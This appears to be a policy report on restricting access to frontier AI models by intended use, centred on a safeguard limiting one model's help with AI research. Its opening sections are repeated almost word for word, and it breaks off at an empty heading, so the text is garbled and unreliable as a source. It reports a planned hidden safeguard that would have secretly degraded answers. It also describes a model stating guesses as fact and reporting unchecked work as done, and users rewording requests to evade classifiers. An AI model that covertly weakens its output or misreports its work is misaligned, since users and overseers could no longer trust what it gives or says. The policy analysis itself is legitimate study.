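# Controlling Access to Frontier AI Models by Intended Use

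## What it means to control a model by its intended use

An end-use control permits or forbids access to a technology based on what the recipient intends to do with it. Governments have long applied such controls to goods with both civilian and military uses. A machine tool that cuts parts for cars can also cut parts for missiles, so a manufacturer may need a government licence to sell it to some buyers but not others. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

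In 2026 the idea was extended to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In June the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with limits on its use for developing other frontier models. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model.

The use at issue here is AI research, meaning work that makes AI models more capable or cheaper to build. It is an awkward thing to restrict, because students and safety researchers do it as well as a provider's direct competitors, and their requests can look much the same. Suppose that a customer asks a frontier model to help design a large pretraining pipeline. Pretraining is the stage in which a new language model learns from an enormous body of text, and the pipeline is the software that feeds the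 text through thousands of chips and recovers when some of them fail. Three customers send this request in identical words:

- A university in Canada wants to study how the choice of training text changes a model's behaviour.
- A rival laboratory in California wants to build a competing frontier model.
- A reseller in Singapore is passing on a request from a client it does not name.

### Weights and hosted access

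A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Most frontier developers keep the weights private and sell hosted access, in which customers send requests to the provider's servers through an app or a programming interface and receive only the responses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale of access. At one end are models no outsider can use. Next come chat apps, programming interfaces, and interfaces that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). At the other end, anyone can download the weights, code and data.

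On this scale, a rule about use depends most on whether a copy of the weights leaves the provider. While the model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can handle each request separately. It can answer one and refuse the next, pass a request to a weaker model, or close the account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers that a developer has over a model it hosts but loses over a downloaded copy, including monitoring use, limiting the rate of use, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model. The rival laboratory could put its pipeline question to its own copy without anyone outside the laboratory knowing.

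*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't retract gpt-oss-120b in this way because it published the model's weights, which users download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Developers also can't rely on safeguards released with the weights. The paper explains that users can trivially switch off any filter outside the model and, with enough fine-tuning, undo the safeguards inside it.

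*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes tracing a model through watermarks in its output and fingerprints that link a modified version to its source, though both are harder to maintain once the weights are public. These might help a developer recognise its model after someone has used it, but they would not let the developer refuse the rival laboratory's request.

Hosting also lets a provider offer the same weights with different safeguards for different users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one set of weights. The public gets Fable 5, which has extra classifiers (programs that sort requests into permitted and restricted categories), while a few vetted partners get Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. A developer can't vary the safeguards in this way among people who have all downloaded the same file.

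A developer can still publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, but it then relies on users' honesty or on a lawsuit after the event. Under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, publicly available software falls outside US export regulations, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software, and weights that anyone may download would seem to qualify as such software. In practice, therefore, control by intended use applies to hosted models and to weights that someone keeps secure. But open weights make research reproducible and reduce dependence on a few companies, so the university might prefer them.

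### Four kinds of rule

BIS tells exporters to establish five facts about a transaction before they ship anything: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. The last concerns support for weapons programmes. The other four each correspond to a kind of rule. An item rule depends on what the supplier transfers, a destination rule on the country it goes to, an end-user rule on the person or organisation that finally uses it (rather than a reseller or other intermediary), and an end-use rule on what it will be used for.

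The table applies one invented rule of each kind to the pipeline request.

| Rule | University in Canada | Rival laboratory in California | Reseller in Singapore | What the provider must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item: no help with large training pipelines | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | The content of the request |
| Destination: customers in Singapore need a licence | Serve | Serve | Refuse without a licence | Where the customer is, and where any clients are |
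| End user: no service to named competitors | Serve | Refuse | Depends on the client | Who finally receives the answer, and who owns them |
| End use: no help with building competing frontier models | Serve | Refuse | Depends on the client's purpose | What the recipient will do with the answer, now and later |

The item rule is the easiest to apply, since the provider needs only the text, but it blocks the university. The destination rule does worse, because the one customer that certainly intends to build a competing model is in California and gets its answer. The end-user rule stops the laboratory when the laboratory applies under its own name, but fails if the laboratory is also the reseller's unnamed client.

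Only the end-use rule restricts exactly the uses its maker wants to restrict. But it is also the only one that depends on a fact the provider cannot learn from the request, the account or the user's location. The university may be truthful about its plans today, and a graduate student may still take the finished code to a start-up next year. The reseller may be honest and not know what its client is planning.

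This explains, I think it is fair to say of most rule-makers, why real controls mix the four kinds.

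## What it means to control a model by its intended use

An end-use control permits or forbids access to a technology depending on how the recipient intends to use it. Governments have long applied such controls to goods with both civilian and military uses. A machine tool that cuts parts for cars can also cut parts for missiles, so its manufacturer may be free to sell it to one buyer but need a government licence to sell it to another. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

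In 2026 this kind of control began to apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In June the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with limits on using it to develop other frontier models. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model.

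The use at issue here is AI research, meaning work that makes AI models more capable or cheaper to build. It is an awkward thing to restrict, because students and safety researchers do it as well as a provider's direct competitors, and their requests can look much the same. Suppose that a customer asks a frontier model to help design a large pretraining pipeline. Pretraining is the stage in which a new language model learns from an enormous body of text, and the pipeline is the software that feeds the text through thousands of chips and recovers when some of them fail. Three customers send this request in identical words:

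- A university in Canada wants to study how the choice of training text changes a model's behaviour.
- A rival laboratory in California wants to build a competing frontier model.
- A reseller in Singapore is passing on a request from a client it does not name.

### Weights and hosted access

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Many frontier developers therefore keep the weights private and sell hosted access, in which the customer sends a request to the provider's servers through an app or a programming interface and receives only the response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale of access. At one end, no outsider can use the model. Next come chat apps and programming interfaces, then interfaces that let customers fine-tune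 the model (train it further on their own examples). At the other end, anyone can download the weights, code and data.

A rule about use depends most, on this scale, on whether a copy of the weights leaves the provider. While the model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can answer one request, refuse the next, pass another to a weaker model, or close the account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers of a developer who hosts a model, including monitoring use, limiting its rate, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model, and points out that the developer has none of these powers over a copy that someone has downloaded. If the rival laboratory puts its pipeline question to a copy it runs itself, nobody outside the laboratory has to know.

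*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b because it published the model's weights, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from the model repository Hugging Face when the paper appeared. Developers also cannot rely on safeguards released with the weights. Casper and colleagues explain that users can trivially switch off any filter outside the model, and with enough fine-tuning they can undo the safeguards inside it.

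*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes tracing a model through watermarks in its output and fingerprints that link a modified version to its source, though both are harder to maintain once the weights are public. These marks might help a developer recognise its model after someone has used it, but they would not let the developer refuse the rival laboratory's request.

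Hosting also lets a provider offer the same weights to different users on different terms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one set of weights. The public gets Fable 5, which has extra classifiers (programs that sort requests into permitted and restricted categories), while a few vetted partners get Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. A developer can't make this distinction among users who have all downloaded the same weights.

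A developer can still publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, but it must then rely on users' honesty or sue after the event. US export law seems to add little control, because BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* excludes publicly available software from the regulations, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software, and weights that anyone may download would seem to fall under this exclusion. In practice, control by intended use therefore applies to hosted models and to weights that someone keeps secure. The university might still prefer open weights, because they make research reproducible and reduce dependence on a few companies.

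### Four kinds of rule

BIS tells exporters to establish what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. It also tells them to establish what else the recipient does, which concerns support for weapons programmes. Each of the first four facts corresponds to a kind of rule. An item rule depends on what the supplier transfers, and a destination rule on the country it goes to. An end-user rule depends on the person or organisation that finally uses the item, not a reseller or other intermediary. An end-use rule depends on what that user does with it.

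The table applies one invented rule of each kind to the pipeline request.

| Rule | University in Canada | Rival laboratory in California | Reseller in Singapore | What the provider must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item: no help with large training pipelines | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | The content of the request |
| Destination: customers in Singapore need a licence | Serve | Serve | Refuse without a licence | Where the customer is, and where any clients are |
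| End user: no service to named competitors | Serve | Refuse | Depends on the client | Who finally receives the answer, and who owns them |
| End use: no help with building competing frontier models | Serve | Refuse | Depends on the client's purpose | What the recipient will do with the answer, now and later |

The item rule is the easiest to apply because the provider only has to look at the text, but it denies help to the university along with everyone else. The destination rule does worse because the one customer that certainly intends to build a competing model is in California, so the rule lets it get an answer. The end-user rule stops the laboratory when the laboratory applies under its own name, but fails if the laboratory is also the reseller's unnamed client.

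Only the end-use rule distinguishes the university from the laboratory by how each intends to use the model, which is the difference that matters. It is also the only rule that depends on a fact the provider cannot learn from the request, the account or the customer's location. Even if the university is telling the truth today, a graduate student may take the finished code to a start-up next year. The reseller may be honest and not know what its client is planning.

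Most real controls mix the four kinds, probably because purpose is hard to check and rule-makers lean on facts that are easier to check. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not use the service to build a competing product or train competing models, which is an end-use rule. They must also keep to the countries Anthropic supports, and they may not give access to people or entities under US sanctions. Resale needs Anthropic's approval, so an unapproved reseller in Singapore is in breach whatever its client wants, and Anthropic does not have to find out the client's purpose. The university is probably safe under these terms, since a model built for a study does not obviously compete with anything. Anthropic's consumer terms are vaguer. They list developing or training any AI model as an example of forbidden competition, and a strict reader could apply that to the university.

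The newest US rule on AI chips, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), combines all four kinds. It covers particular advanced chips. Exporters need a licence to ship them to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. They now also need a licence to ship them to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, including Singapore, unless the chips are for US-headquartered companies. The rule also has an exemption by purpose, for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops.

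The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes the data-centre provision as an end-use control. BIS is concerned about the training of advanced models, but by the firm's account the test is whether the exporter knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in the places the rule targets. The label is therefore a little generous, since the rule uses the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing power as proxies for the intended use.

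The United States has also tried a plain item rule for models. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the entry for model weights from the Commerce Control List, the government's list of controlled items. BIS can still apply rules about users and uses to anything subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on that list.

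### Three places to apply a rule about use

The model provider is closest to the request and can read the text, compare it with the account's other traffic and refuse within seconds. Anthropic's commercial customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service, and the company may suspend them if it reasonably believes they are breaking the rules. But the provider does not see what happens to the pipeline code afterwards, and if it refuses, the rival laboratory's engineers can write the code themselves or ask another model.

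Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have a different kind of control. A laboratory that depends on rented chips cannot train its model if the cloud companies refuse to supply them, no matter who wrote the code for its pipeline. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and who pays. It may know much less about what the chips are used for, since two large training runs with different purposes can look alike to it. Size gives some indication, since the university's experiment is likely to be far smaller than the laboratory's run, and a rule with a size threshold would exempt the experiment.

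The state acts through licences. It can bind every provider and cloud company within its jurisdiction at once, which no company can do, but it sees few transactions itself and relies on firms to question their customers. Those questions can extend to the customers' own clients. BIS (2025) warned in a May policy statement that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction, and that some exports might therefore need a licence. The law-firm alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* describes one case in which the exporter knows that a foreign cloud company will use the chips to train a model for certain clients, and that the model will serve one of those ends. Whether the export needs a licence then depends on the intended use of a model that has not yet been trained and that belongs to the customer's client.

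BIS (2026) issued the November 2026 rule to stop companies getting round limits on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries. The rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. Morrison Foerster notes that it also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that acquired its chips for a permitted purpose may need a licence before it starts serving restricted companies above the threshold.

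### Enforceability and legitimacy

This report calls a rule enforceable if it changes what its targets can do. Suppose the provider refuses the rival laboratory every time. If the laboratory gets equally good help from another model an hour later, the rule has achieved nothing, even though the provider applied it perfectly. If the laboratory loses three months, the rule has had an effect, even though the laboratory still builds its model. Enforceability therefore comes in degrees, and it depends as much on the available substitutes as on how well the provider detects forbidden purposes.

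Legitimacy depends on whether the rule-maker has authority, good reasons and a fair procedure. A provider has authority over its own service by contract, but it has a commercial motive to refuse a rival laboratory, alongside any concern for safety. A state has the authority of law but can exercise it in secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, raises the procedural questions of who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those left out. It contrasts the European Union's AI Office, whose powers to examine models rest on a published statute, with a US executive order of June 2026 that uses a classified threshold to pick the models the government may preview before release.

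A rule can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If a provider cut off every Canadian university overnight, without a reason or an appeal, the measure would be highly effective but very hard to defend. After open debate, a parliament might forbid the use of published weights to design large training runs, with an exemption for universities and a right of appeal. Few people could object to that procedure, but the rival laboratory could ignore the law in private by using a downloaded copy on its own machines.

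Making a rule easier to enforce can also make it less legitimate. To catch the reseller's client, the provider could require every reseller to name its clients, or it could refuse all help with training pipelines. Either step would make evasion harder, but it would also produce overreach, a burden on people and uses that the rule was never meant to stop. The first would force clients with ordinary business to disclose it, and the second would deny the university help. How much of that burden is acceptable depends partly on how much the rule holds back the rival laboratory. If the laboratory can get the same help elsewhere, the provider would struggle to justify the burden to the university.

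## AI research as a restricted use: the case of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5's limits on AI research in the model's system card of 9 June 2026. A system card describes how a developer tested a model and what safeguards it added. The announcement was on page 13 of the 319-page card, but critics were quoting it within a day.

The limits applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", where an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots such as Claude. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original passage, which gave three examples: building pretraining pipelines, building distributed training infrastructure (the software that divides one training run among many chips), and designing accelerators (chips made for AI work). The pipeline request from the university, the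 rival laboratory and the reseller fits the first two examples.

Fable 5 also had visible limits on cybersecurity and biology. A user whose request triggered one saw a notice and got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic expected this fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. For AI research, there was to be no notice. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer by changing the prompt or adjusting the model itself. The rival laboratory's engineers might have received code that looked sound but was worse than Fable 5's best, with no way to know why.

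Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026), and that this traffic would come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the personal wiki jc-aiwiki. These figures cover all use of the model, and very few people design large training runs, so the share affected could be high among those who do. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the estimate, since the affected users would not know that they were affected.

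### The objections and the reversal

The reaction was immediate and mostly hostile. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former AI policy official in the Trump White House, who called it "shockingly hostile". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepts that Anthropic is within its rights to run the visible filters, however frustrating they are, but treats the hidden filter as the damaging part.

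Critics in Fortune made much the same point, that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. A customer who gets a refusal can reword the request, complain, or go to another provider, but one who gets a secretly weakened answer can do none of these and can't tell a mistaken flag from a correct one. The Canadian university, for example, might have run an experiment on bad code and published the result.

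Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. Fortune (2026) quotes his counter-proposal that the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else gets access. By definition, the frontier would then stop advancing. Anthropic was not offering anything like this. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the company favoured having the option of a coordinated slowdown but would not pause alone.

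Anthropic argued in its defence that its terms already forbade customers to develop competing models, and that enforcing the ban technically "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms." This seems right as an argument for enforcement, since a ban that exists only in a contract deprives honest customers of the model's help and leaves it to dishonest ones. But a visible block would also enforce the ban. Concealment makes the block harder to evade, because people who can see which requests set off a filter can learn to word them differently.

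On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it called the original design "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping the whole category of refusals would have been much better.

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. According to the changelog, the safeguard is no longer "different in nature" from the others on Fable 5. The rewritten passage contains no estimate of the traffic affected. The original card and articles based on it therefore describe a mechanism that Anthropic no longer uses. For instance, the jc-aiwiki entry describes an "invisible safeguard tier" in the present tense.

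### How the revised safeguard works

In the revised design, a classifier screens requests for topics connected with accelerating frontier AI development. Anthropic's apps automatically send flagged requests to the most recent Opus model and show the user which model answered. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists as "frontier_llm". Developers can set up an automatic retry on another Claude model.

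According to Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files, memory and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a flag. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, and it may switch again if the original request is still in the conversation. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

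Anthropic charges API users for blocked requests in this category even when the model has produced no output. It says this is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards, and that it charges only in categories where it measures few false alarms. An innocent researcher whose request is flagged still pays. Evaders can learn from visible blocks what the classifier catches, and the charge makes this more expensive. It may therefore restore a little of the protection Anthropic lost when it gave up concealment.

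Anthropic published a test that gives some idea of how much a flagged user loses. The task is to make a small language model train faster, and the score is the size of the speed-up. When Anthropic re-ran it in June on a fixed type of processor, Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, made training about 70 times faster on average. Opus 4.8, the fallback at launch, made it about 33 times faster. The fallback therefore roughly halved the speed-up, at least on this task, which is a much smaller job than building a pipeline for thousands of chips. An older model, Opus 4.7, made training about 51 times faster. The transcripts show that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements, but its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so a user who kept asking for more might have lost less than the averages suggest.

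The loss also changes as Anthropic updates the fallback model. The help article now lists Opus 5 as the fallback for frontier development requests. On Anthropic's own index of general capability, published in September, Opus 5 scores 160.7 and Mythos 5 scores 159.5, a difference well within the margin of error. By this measure, a flagged request now goes to a model about as capable as the one Anthropic was protecting in June. Fable 5.1 may still have an advantage in AI research. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, found that Mythos 5.1, the twin of Fable 5.1, did markedly better than Opus 5 in a contest to train a small language model quickly. But the safeguard withholds only the lead that Anthropic's best model has over its second best, and only for a few months at a time.

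### A rule about purpose, applied by topic

In the revised card, Anthropic says the safeguard is there because it worries about speeding up other developers who may build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It adds that the safeguard makes Claude less attractive for use in rivals' research programmes, where a model that turned out to have harmful aims of its own could do damage.

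The classifier screens requests by topic, so it is an item rule used in place of an end-use rule. The university, the rival laboratory and the reseller all get the same result unless the classifier detects something else in their files or conversations. Anthropic wrote that the classifiers are narrow and "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". That can be true of research in general and still not help the university, because its project needs a pretraining pipeline.

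The end-use rule in Anthropic's contract covers competing models, while the classifier covers frontier models. A start-up that builds a small chatbot to undercut Claude on price breaks the contract, but it may never set off the classifier because it is probably not advancing the frontier. A public laboratory that trains a very large model for its own scientists could set off the classifier without breaking the contract, because it may be at the frontier without competing for customers.

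Anthropic's documents mix two aims: to avoid accelerating dangerous AI development and to stop competitors. In the card, Anthropic justifies the safeguard by the pace of AI development. But its developer documentation defines the "frontier_llm" category as requests that could help with "the development of competing AI models", and a heading in the card calls the original version "competitive use safeguards". The first aim gives no reason to block the small chatbot, while the second gives no reason to block the public laboratory. Which aim applies therefore affects who can fairly complain about being blocked, and the ambiguity feeds the suspicion that a company is restricting its rivals in the name of safety.

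### Later models and other companies

The safeguard is still in place. The help article covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and lists frontier LLM development among the requests that may fall back. However, Anthropic has given the safeguard less prominence since June. The June card has a section on new safeguards that covers AI development. The introduction to the September card for Fable 5.1 has no such section and uses biology and cybersecurity to illustrate the model's additional safeguards. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), also refers to strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the two versions differ "primarily in biology and cybersecurity".

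The published examples have changed, however. In June they were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and accelerator design. The help article omits pretraining pipelines, keeps the other two, and adds "kernel development for certain non-standard chips". (A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, directly on a chip.) Because these are only examples, requests about pretraining pipelines may still be restricted, and a pipeline that spreads data over thousands of chips is arguably distributed training infrastructure.

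Anthropic runs one verification programme for the life sciences and another for cybersecurity, through which vetted organisations can get a version of the model with fewer limits in their field. AI researchers seem to have no equivalent programme to apply for. Such a programme would be harder to design because the best-qualified applicants would often work for Anthropic's competitors.

Contract terms against building competing models are common in the industry. Since 2023, OpenAI's terms of use have forbidden customers to use the output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. In 2025, Google's additional terms for the Gemini API forbade using the service to develop competing models. Meta's licence for Llama 2, whose weights it published in 2023, went further and forbade using the output to improve any other large language model. Meta relaxed this in 2024 with Llama 3.1, allowing developers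 to train other models on Llama's output but requiring them to put "Llama" at the start of the name of any such model they distributed.

Technical enforcement is less common and has mostly targeted distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models since it released o1 in 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, with no fallback. Hiding the reasoning does not stop a rival laboratory from getting engineering help with its pipeline, because that doesn't require copying the model. By the end of 2025, none of OpenAI, Google and Meta had announced a classifier that rejects requests for help with training infrastructure. Meta could not have enforced one on downloaded copies of Llama.

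### Five requests near the boundary

Anthropic does not define "frontier" or give a threshold of model size or computing power in the revised card's description of the safeguard or in the help article, so a customer has to reason from the examples. Five ordinary kinds of work show how much a customer can infer from them.

A shop wants to fine-tune a small open model on its own records so that it can sort customer emails. Nothing in the published wording on frontier development covers this. The commercial terms do not obviously cover it either, since an email sorter does not compete with Claude, though the shop would be wise to avoid using a consumer account, where the terms are vaguer. The answer under the commercial terms would change if the shop planned to sell the model as a general assistant. If the shop collected its training examples by asking Claude to write out its full reasoning,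 it would run into the separate block on extracting reasoning, whatever it planned to do with the model.

**Speeding up ordinary GPU code.** Developers train most large models on GPUs, which people also use for weather forecasts and video games. The help article mentions only "certain non-standard chips", which implies that kernels for common GPUs are allowed. This boundary is odd if the concern is acceleration, because a faster kernel for a common GPU could help a rival laboratory a great deal and would be allowed, while a hobbyist with an unusual chip might be stopped. Anthropic probably draws the line here because many harmless users write ordinary GPU code, and because people who write kernels for unusual chips are more likely to work for a chip maker or a large AI developer. The type of chip is then a rough guide to who the customer is, but it doesn't show what the code will be used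 for, since the same kernel can run a weather model or a training job.

Suppose a student wants to reproduce a paper that describes a way to split a model across many chips, using only eight. The student is nowhere near the frontier, so on a natural reading of that word the safeguard should not apply. But the request is about distributed training infrastructure, and much of the code would look the same for eight thousand chips. The student may also attach the paper, which the classifier will check along with the question. Anthropic acknowledges that "benign machine learning work can also trigger this category." The relevant fact is how much computing power the student has. A request with the same wording would look quite different if the student had access to a company's cluster.

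The published wording does not cover testing what a model can do, since testing is not development. But tests of AI research ability consist of AI research tasks. The contest METR used before the release of Mythos 5.1, for example, is about training a language model faster, so an outside tester who gave Fable 5.1 similar tasks would appear to be asking for help with model training. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the safeguards affected independent tests of Fable 5. Most evaluators used the API, where flagged questions were refused. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 answered flagged questions instead, and the switch was recorded in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators who did not search the logs would have given Fable 5 a score based partly on Opus 4.8's answers.

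A relationship with Anthropic would change the answer for an evaluator. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, including the model's visible reasoning. This arrangement is sensible for METR, but it means the developer chooses who can measure the restricted ability properly. The hidden version would have been even worse for independent testers, because they would have recorded the weakened answers as the model's real performance.

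**Alignment research** aims to make AI models behave as people intend, and it is the hardest of the five to classify. Much of it involves small experiments or the study of existing models, which the wording does not cover. But a group that wants to know whether a change in pretraining makes a model more honest has to pretrain models. If the effect appears only in large ones, the group needs the same infrastructure as a company building a product. Its request would be covered despite its good purpose, because the classifier has no category for purpose.

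Knowing who will use the trained model and whether the group will publish its methods would help, but even honest, complete answers might not settle the question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, grew largely out of alignment research and then became a standard step in making commercial chatbots useful. A provider would have helped with the early work if it judged the researchers' intentions, but might have refused if it judged the effect on the pace of AI development.

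## The argument for restricting AI research, premise by premise

Anyone who restricts help with AI research, whether a company or a government, relies on something like this argument:

1. Access to frontier models speeds up AI research materially.
2. Faster progress by some actors raises risk, because their safeguards are weaker or their aims are hostile.
3. Denying those actors access slows them down.
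4. The gain in safety exceeds the cost to everyone else.

Someone can accept some of these premises and reject others. For example, a person who thinks that AI speeds up research everywhere and that all the leading developers are about equally dangerous accepts premise 1 but rejects premise 2. That person would probably want to slow everyone down rather than deny access to a few.

### Premise 1: access speeds up AI research

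Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for automated AI research. The company's models cross it if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. Anthropic tests for dramatic acceleration by looking for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

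In the June system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 met neither condition. Staff had used the model heavily in their work and did not find it close to replacing them, especially senior staff. The company also searched 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it was not.

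The evidence on pace was weaker. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one capability index and plots its best models over time. Mythos Preview, released in April, had jumped above the old trend. If that jump had started a compounding acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the trend, but the gap was about the same. Anthropic therefore inferred a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. However, the two models came out two months apart and scored 161.3 and 158.9, with margins of error of about four points, which is very little data for distinguishing a jump from a change of slope. Anthropic also relied on unpublished internal measures. It said these showed a real speed-up that was well short of a doubling and "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

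METR ran a version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. This supports Anthropic's conclusion about replacing researchers, but a model that falls well short of replacing researchers can still make them much faster. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

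By the autumn the evidence had shifted. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Using Anthropic's index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

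METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

This is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

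Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. It also found that AI has automated some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

Tests of original research also give conflicting results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, cites an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which Claude models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with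 a similar amount of time. The most likely explanation is that models are much better at improving a score someone has defined than at finding a new idea worth testing.

Together, these results make it fairly clear that AI now speeds up AI research, at least at some companies. They don't establish how large the effect is, and IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in capabilities as of August.

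A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt premise 1, because the measurements mostly describe a developer using its own models. Anthropic's staff have unreleased models, a huge supply of computing power and tools built around their own code. A customer of Fable 5 has much less, so its speed-up could be far smaller. This is a good objection when the customer is a university, but it is less convincing for the rival laboratory in California, which has its own engineers and chips. The help that Anthropic measured was also mainly in engineering, which is the kind of help a customer needs to design a pretraining pipeline.

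The sceptic could add that the restricted model should be compared with the next best model the laboratory can use. Suppose the restricted model would double the laboratory's speed and the next best would multiply it by 1.8. Work that takes a year without AI would take six months with the restricted model and about six months and three weeks with the next best. AI could therefore speed up research greatly even if withholding one model slows it only slightly.

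### Restricting before the threshold

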